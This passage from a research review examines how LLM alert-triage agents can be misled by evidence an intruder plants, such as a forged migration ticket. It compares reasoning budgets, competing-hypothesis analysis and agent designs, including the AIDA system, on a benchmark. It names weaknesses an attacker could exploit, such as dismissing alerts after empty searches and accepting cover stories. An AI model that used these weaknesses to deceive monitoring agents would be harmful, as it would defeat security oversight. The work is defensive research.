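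Another test by Gema and colleagues fits this account. Models predicted students' grades from their habits, and study hours were the best predictor. With a larger reasoning budget, Claude Opus 4 relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which are plausible but weaker predictors. When the prompt included other students' habits and actual grades, the predictions stayed closely tied to study hours at every budget. These examples also improved predictions made without reasoning, so they may have helped by supplying information rather than by giving the model something to check while reasoning.

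A model needs more than access to a record, as the impossible statistic shows. It also has to know what to look for. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), models could find and interpret a decisive result in a full experimental record, but they struggled to predict what result each competing explanation would produce. An agent investigating the export has to realise that a real migration would normally put the new server in the inventory. It also has to consider the right explanation. *HESP* (2026) gives the example of a web-server alert that a simple check of an administration panel's settings could explain, but only an investigator still considering that explanation will check them.

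For the database export, the two effects predict different results from extra reasoning:

| What the agent can read | If reasoning checks | If reasoning elaborates |
|---|---|---|
| The forged ticket alone | Little change in the verdict | More confidence in the migration |
| The ticket and a chat message from the same account | Little change, because one person could have written both | More confidence, because the two agree |
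| The ticket and an inventory that does not list the server | Fewer wrong closures | An excuse for the gap, such as a slow inventory update |

An experiment could tell them apart by running one model with reasoning on and off, both with and without access to the inventory. If reasoning helps by leading the model to check the inventory, it should reduce wrong closures mainly when the inventory is available. Researchers could also change only the inventory entry and see whether the verdict changes. They would need to include genuine migrations too, to rule out the possibility that reasoning just makes the model more suspicious of everything.

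Reading a model's reasoning would not reliably show whether misleading evidence affected its answer. Kraishan cites earlier work in which reasoning models usually did not mention the hints that had influenced them. Pradhan and Goley found that a model can also write down a valid objection and then ignore it.

### Reasoning and planted artifacts

Very little of this evidence involves planted artifacts. Canale's test of cover stories found a small gap between Gemini 4, run at a low reasoning setting, and flash-lite, but these are different models, so the gap can't be attributed to reasoning. The two configurations that Liu and Gao ran with reasoning on were also different models, and false assurances lowered detection in only one.

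No published experiment appears to have tested one model on the same forged ticket at several levels of reasoning. Defenders therefore have no measurements showing that a larger reasoning budget protects against this kind of evidence. An agent gets new evidence by checking the inventory, not by thinking longer about a careful forgery.

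## Trials of alternative hypotheses and independent challenge

An agent has a reason to check the server inventory only while it thinks the export might not be a migration. Two ways to keep that possibility open are to make the agent compare several explanations from the start and to have someone else challenge its conclusion before the alert closes.

### The eight steps of ACH

Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, describes how analysts usually work. They pick the explanation that seems likeliest, look at whether the evidence supports it, and stop if it does. They seldom notice that most of the same evidence would support other explanations too. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* offers ACH as a remedy, in eight steps:

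1. List the possible explanations, preferably with people who see the problem differently.
2. List the evidence and assumptions for and against each one, including anything that ought to be there but isn't.
3. Draw a matrix with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each explanation.
4. Reword the explanations if necessary, and remove evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart.
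5. Go down each column and try to disprove the explanation. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the best.
6. Ask how the conclusion would change if a few key pieces of evidence were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the explanations are, not only the winner.
8. Say what future observations would change the conclusion.

Heuer argues that deception should stay on the list of hypotheses until evidence rules it out, or at least until a systematic search finds no sign of it. An initial lack of signs isn't enough, because a good deception leaves few. In 1998, US intelligence reported no indication that India would soon test nuclear weapons, and India then tested them. Heuer points out that a country hiding its preparations would have given no indication, just like a country with no plans to test.

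### The database export in a matrix

Suppose the analyst considers three explanations for the export: a planned migration, theft by an outsider with the administrator's password, and theft by the administrator. In the matrix, C means consistent and I means inconsistent. The last row is a new invented fact.

| Evidence | Planned migration | Stolen password | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large export at 02:10 to a new server | C | C | C |
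| Ticket, chat message and script name | C | C | C |
| Inventory does not list the new server | I | C | C |
| Administrator's account logged in from an unfamiliar country | I | C | I |

The ticket gets a C in every column, because a real migration normally has a ticket, an outsider with the password can write one, and the administrator can write one without stealing anything. It therefore doesn't help distinguish between the hypotheses, and step 4 removes it along with the export itself. In the two remaining rows, the stolen password has no marks against it, the insider has one, and the migration has two.

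A row of Cs roughly matches the earlier likelihood ratio of 0.8, which allowed for forgery. If thieves hardly ever forged tickets, the ticket would be strong evidence of a migration, but the matrix would look the same. Heuer suggests writing probabilities in the cells as a refinement, which would at least require the analyst to estimate how likely forgery is.

ACH goes wrong if the analyst reasons that thieves don't file tickets and marks the ticket as inconsistent with theft. How badly it goes wrong depends on the other rows:

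| How the analyst treats the three notes | Marks against migration | Against stolen password | Against insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent with everything | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Inconsistent with theft, as one row | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Inconsistent with theft, as three rows | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| The same three rows, with the inventory and logins unchecked | 0 | 3 | 3 |

In the last two cases, the migration hypothesis comes out ahead. The scoring can count three notes by one author three times. As safeguards, Heuer suggests marking how easily somebody could fake each item and, in step 6, looking at the key evidence as a deception planner would. Both depend on the analyst asking who could have written the ticket, and an analyst who asks that probably would have marked it correctly already.

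### Trials with human analysts

The experiment on the USS Iowa explosion partly tested ACH, and Lehner and colleagues published the results in a journal in 2008. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) summarises the results: ACH reduced confirmation bias in participants without analytic experience but not in experienced ones, who had shown less of it to begin with. ACH did not make participants more willing to abandon one explanation for another.

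Dhami and colleagues ran a larger trial with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had been in the job for 14 months on average. Half were trained in ACH for half a day and then had to use it. The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They were given the size of each tribe and 12 facts about the man, such as his languages and whether he had a job, along with how common each fact was in each tribe. The best answer was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46%. With ACH, 9 of 25 analysts chose it (36%), compared with 8 of 24 without (33%). With groups this small, the trial could easily have missed a benefit or harm of 20 percentage points.

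The trial was a weak test of ACH as Heuer designed it, because only five of the 25 analysts followed his rule of counting only inconsistent evidence. Most added up the evidence for and against each hypothesis. In nine cases, the analyst's final conclusion didn't match their own matrix.

ACH also gives no guidance on accounting for how common each explanation was before the evidence came in. Three of the analysts using ACH took the size of the tribes into account, compared with 13 of those working without it. Tribe size mattered a lot in this task because the 12 facts alone slightly favour the wrong tribe, the Acanda, which makes up only 5% of the population. Alert triage has the same structure because attacks are rare. An agent that used ACH and didn't account for this would escalate more alerts, and the mistake would look like an improvement in a test that counted only missed attacks.

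In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) analysed the probabilities that the same 50 people gave. The ACH group was better at judging which facts were useful but slightly less accurate overall. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up properly and then averaging them across analysts cut the error by 61%. Averaging would probably help less if all the analysts had read the same forged ticket.

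Two more trials found little benefit from ACH. Whitesmith reported in 2019 that it did not reduce confirmation bias or the effect of the order in which evidence arrived. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021), participants leaned towards evidence that cleared the suspect whether or not they used ACH, so there was no bias towards guilt for it to correct. Those who used ACH also seem not to have applied it properly.

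Mandel and colleagues blame the scoring rule as well as the users. Suppose one explanation has four strongly supporting facts and one strong contradiction, scored −2, while another has almost no support and one mild contradiction, scored −1. ACH ranks the second explanation higher because it ignores the support. Ignoring support discards useful information when the evidence is genuine. The rule is easier to defend when an opponent may have planted some of the evidence, because support for a false explanation is the easiest kind to forge. This defence is only partial, since an intruder could also plant records that seem to contradict a theft.

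These results do not show whether ACH helps against forged evidence. In the British trial, the captive had taken a truth serum, so the analysts knew all the evidence was accurate.

A simpler remedy is to tell people to "consider the opposite". Dhami and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment by Lord, Lepper and Preston, in which people dismissed contrary evidence less readily after imagining how they would have reacted if it had pointed the other way. An analyst whose inventory does not list the server could similarly ask how they would have reacted if it did. But that question is not about who wrote the ticket, so a prompt meant to address planted evidence would probably have to mention the possibility of forgery.

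### Twelve analytic techniques for models

Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, tested whether such techniques help language models think of explanations. They built 988 cases from research papers, company accounts, reports on IT outages and accident investigations by removing the conclusions and leaving the facts. Fifteen models proposed hypotheses, first in a single pass and then with 12 techniques to choose from. The techniques included ACH, brainstorming, devil's advocacy and imagining that the leading hypothesis had turned out wrong.

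A judge model compared the sets of hypotheses in pairs, judging each pair twice with the positions swapped. The researchers converted its verdicts into chess-style ratings centred on 1,500. Human experts also made 1,500 comparisons in three of the six subjects, which produced nearly the same overall ranking of the models.

The techniques raised the rating of Kimi K2.5 by 88 points and lowered that of Claude Opus 4.6 by 58. Nine models gained and six lost, and the average change was almost zero. The techniques raised ratings by about 25 points on average in the three investigative subjects (finance, IT outages and accidents) and lowered them by about as much in the three scientific ones. Models were asked for one hypothesis in the scientific cases and several in the investigative ones, so comparing alternatives may help mainly when the model is allowed to report them. For IT outages, the subject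 most similar to alert triage, the average gain was 13 points, which is small compared with the gap of more than 350 points between the best and worst models.

Zhong and colleagues noticed that some models developed a wide range of explanations while using the techniques but submitted only a few. They call this failure candidate compression. A triage agent could similarly consider theft in its notes but leave it out of its verdict.

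The experiment can't show whether analysis of competing hypotheses works, because the models chose their own techniques and there are no separate results for each technique. The judge rated how well grounded, distinct and useful the hypotheses were, but not whether the model would go on to pick the true one. A model could score well for listing forgery as a possibility and still close the alert.

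### Five agent designs and their empty searches

The most relevant trial of independent challenge, by Tsegai and colleagues, uses their benchmark ALERT-BENCH, which replays four days of recorded network activity that includes a multi-stage attack. An agent gets one alert and has to search the logs for everything else. GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, triaged 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack, under five common designs.

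Direct-Prompt makes a few searches and answers in one pass. ReAct chooses each search after reading the previous result, and Self-Consistency takes a majority vote of three ReAct runs. In Self-Refine, the model criticises and revises its own verdict. In Chain-of-Verification, it writes questions to check its verdict, answers them, and then revises the verdict. Direct-Prompt, the simplest design, did best, missing 40.4% of the attack alerts. Chain-of-Verification missed 70.2% and used more than six times as many tokens as Direct-Prompt.

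The agents often dismissed an alert because they had found nothing. When none of its searches returned a record, ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search did. Four of the five agent designs dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts after finding nothing. This is the error Heuer saw in the reports on India. An empty search shows only that one query matched no records, and a badly chosen query will match none even if there was an attack.

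The habit would be easy to miss in practice because most alerts are harmless. Across the five designs, agents that had found nothing closed 937 harmless alerts and 211 attack alerts, so they were correct in about 80% of these cases. Attacks that leave few traces may also be harder to recognise for other reasons, which could explain part of the link.

### Self-review

The agents became less accurate when they reviewed their own work. Self-Refine changed 16 wrong verdicts and 79 right ones. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 verdicts and made 132 correct ones wrong. Self-Refine mostly turned dismissals into escalations, which raised false alarms from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification turned many correct escalations into dismissals, which reduced the number of attacks caught from 121 to 67.

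These counts make the reviews look worse at finding mistakes than they were. The published scores imply that Self-Refine started with roughly 1,130 right verdicts and 117 wrong ones, so its review overturned 7% of the right verdicts and 14% of the wrong ones. For Chain-of-Verification, the shares were about 12% and 21%. Both reviews were somewhat better than chance at picking out mistakes, but right verdicts outnumbered wrong ones by nearly ten to one, so a review had to be far more selective to improve accuracy.

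Self-Refine made 74 of its 95 changes without finding any new record, only by reinterpreting what it had already read. Tsegai and colleagues conclude that a review needs a separate context so that the reviewer doesn't inherit the investigator's reasoning.

### AIDA's challenger and judge

Their own system, AIDA, divides the work among four components. An investigator decides what to search for, and ordinary software runs the searches and records the results, including empty ones, in a log that nobody can overwrite. The investigator must then commit to a verdict and cite its evidence. A challenger sees the verdict and evidence but not the reasoning that connects them, and either points out a contradiction or names something missing. A judge then decides the case or sends it back for another round of searching.

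Closing an alert also has stricter requirements than escalating it. The judge may close an alert only if the evidence explains the activity as harmless, or if the investigation was complete enough and the alert itself contains no sign of an attack.

On the same 1,247 alerts and with the same model, AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the five other designs. Because 18.0% of the alerts were attacks, the higher rate did not reflect indiscriminate suspicion. AIDA ran an average of 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. It cost about 11 cents per alert, compared with under 2 cents for the cheapest design.

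### Challenge or a higher bar?

It would be natural to credit the challenger with catching the missed attacks, but it caught none. The judge overruled the investigator on 31 alerts, and in all 31 the investigator had wanted to escalate something harmless. The investigator's first verdicts can therefore be reconstructed:

| | Attack alerts missed, out of 225 | False alarms, out of 1,022 |
|---|---|---|
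| Direct-Prompt | 91 | 1 |
| AIDA's investigator, before the challenge | 7 | 43 |
| AIDA's final verdict | 7 | 12 |

All of the reduction in missed attacks came before the challenge stage. The challenge and the judge then removed 31 of 43 false alarms without losing an attack. This is valuable because it makes a suspicious investigator practical, but removing false alarms is the opposite of reopening an alert that an agent has wrongly closed.

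A smaller test on 300 alerts, 54 of them attacks, removed one role at a time:

| Who took part | Attack alerts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator only | 4 | 5 |
| Investigator and challenger, who decides | 3 | 9 |
| Investigator and judge | 2 | 4 |
| All three | 4 | 1 |

The investigator alone missed no more attacks than the full system. Letting the challenger decide produced the most false alarms, a statistically significant increase over the full system. The challenger's own contribution was not statistically significant, and including the challenger more than doubled the number of tokens.

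The higher bar for dismissal more likely explains the fall in misses, because it isn't confined to the judge. The investigator's prompt also describes dismissal as the higher-stakes decision and a missed attack as far worse than a needless escalation. But the same prompt contains an instruction to try other searches when the first return nothing, and guidance that in scanning attacks the alert's own text is often the only signal and that finding no related events doesn't make such an alert harmless. No test removed any of these instructions, so how much each contributed is unknown. Giving Direct-Prompt the same instructions would have been an easy way to find out.

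The advice about scanning fits this benchmark very well. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from scans of a website, and two detection rules for failed web requests raised all but five. Neither rule fired on harmless activity in the sample, so a program that escalated only their alerts would have missed five attacks and raised no false alarms, beating AIDA on both counts. Nobody could have written that program without seeing the answers, but its score suggests that the main difficulty was recognising a web scan, which takes much less investigation than deciding whether a company planned a migration.

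Tsegai and colleagues had adjusted AIDA's prompts on 170 other alerts from the same attack, so they also tested it on a second recording with more varied attacks, including data theft. AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts, with two false alarms. The challenge corrected seven needless escalations and, again, no other errors. For the missed alert, the investigator searched for a web address that appeared only once in the logs and found only the original alert. The challenger and the judge read the same limited evidence and agreed with the dismissal.

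The choice of model mattered as much as the design. AIDA did as well with Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, as with GPT-4.1, but with Llama 3.1 8B it missed over 90% of the attack alerts.

### How AIDA might handle a forged ticket

ALERT-BENCH contains no planted evidence, and its agents could search only security logs, not tickets or chat. Tsegai and colleagues suggest adding records of changes and approved maintenance. Those records would also give an intruder somewhere to plant a cover story.

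AIDA's requirement for dismissing an alert may then be easier for an intruder to meet than it looks. The judge requires evidence that explains the activity as harmless, and a forged migration ticket would provide it. The requirement protects against closing an alert because a search found nothing, but an intruder can plant a ticket for the search to find. A stricter requirement could be that the explanation come from a record the suspect account could not have written, but AIDA's prompts contain no mention of forgery and no instruction to check who wrote a record.

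The challenger might not help much either. It cannot search, so it would receive the same ticket as the investigator, plus the investigator's verdict and stated confidence, which could bias it toward the same verdict. Pareschi warns that the first agent in a group to reach a confident conclusion can lead the others to adopt it. Still, the challenger can request missing evidence. If it requested a check of whether the new server was in the inventory, and the judge sent the investigator to look, AIDA would catch the forgery. But with GPT-4.1, the judge never requested another round in 1,247 alerts.

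### What a fair trial would need

A trial on planted artifacts would have to separate the effects that AIDA's results combine. Each comparison below would change one thing and keep the rest the same:

| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| The same theft with and without a forged ticket | How many dismissals the ticket causes |
| A forged ticket and a genuine one | Whether a remedy spots forgery or only makes the agent suspicious |
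| An ordinary and a higher bar for dismissal, each with and without a challenger | Which of the two prevents wrong closures |
| A challenger that can search and one that can only reread | Whether new evidence or a fresh look matters more |
| A prompt for alternatives, a prompt that names forgery, and filler of the same length | Whether the wording matters |

The researchers should compare remedies at the same number of escalations, because any agent can miss fewer attacks by closing fewer alerts. They would also need both cases in which an independent record contradicts the ticket and cases in which none does. In the second group, the best possible result is an escalation, because an agent that confidently reported a forgery would have no independent evidence for it. The trial should also include other remedies, such as checking each claim in a separate call, warning about an author's intent,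 or Canale's fixed limits on what a model may close.

A realistic trial should also let the attacker practise on the complete system, because cover stories written to fool a single agent may fail against a challenger that their author never considered.

A trial would need about 200 thefts in each condition to show that a remedy cuts wrong dismissals from 20% to 10%, or fewer if every condition used the same thefts. The thefts would have to be separate cases, unlike ALERT-BENCH's 225 attack alerts, which all came from a single campaign. Of those alerts, 126 came from one stage of the campaign, in which the attacker guessed folder names on a website.
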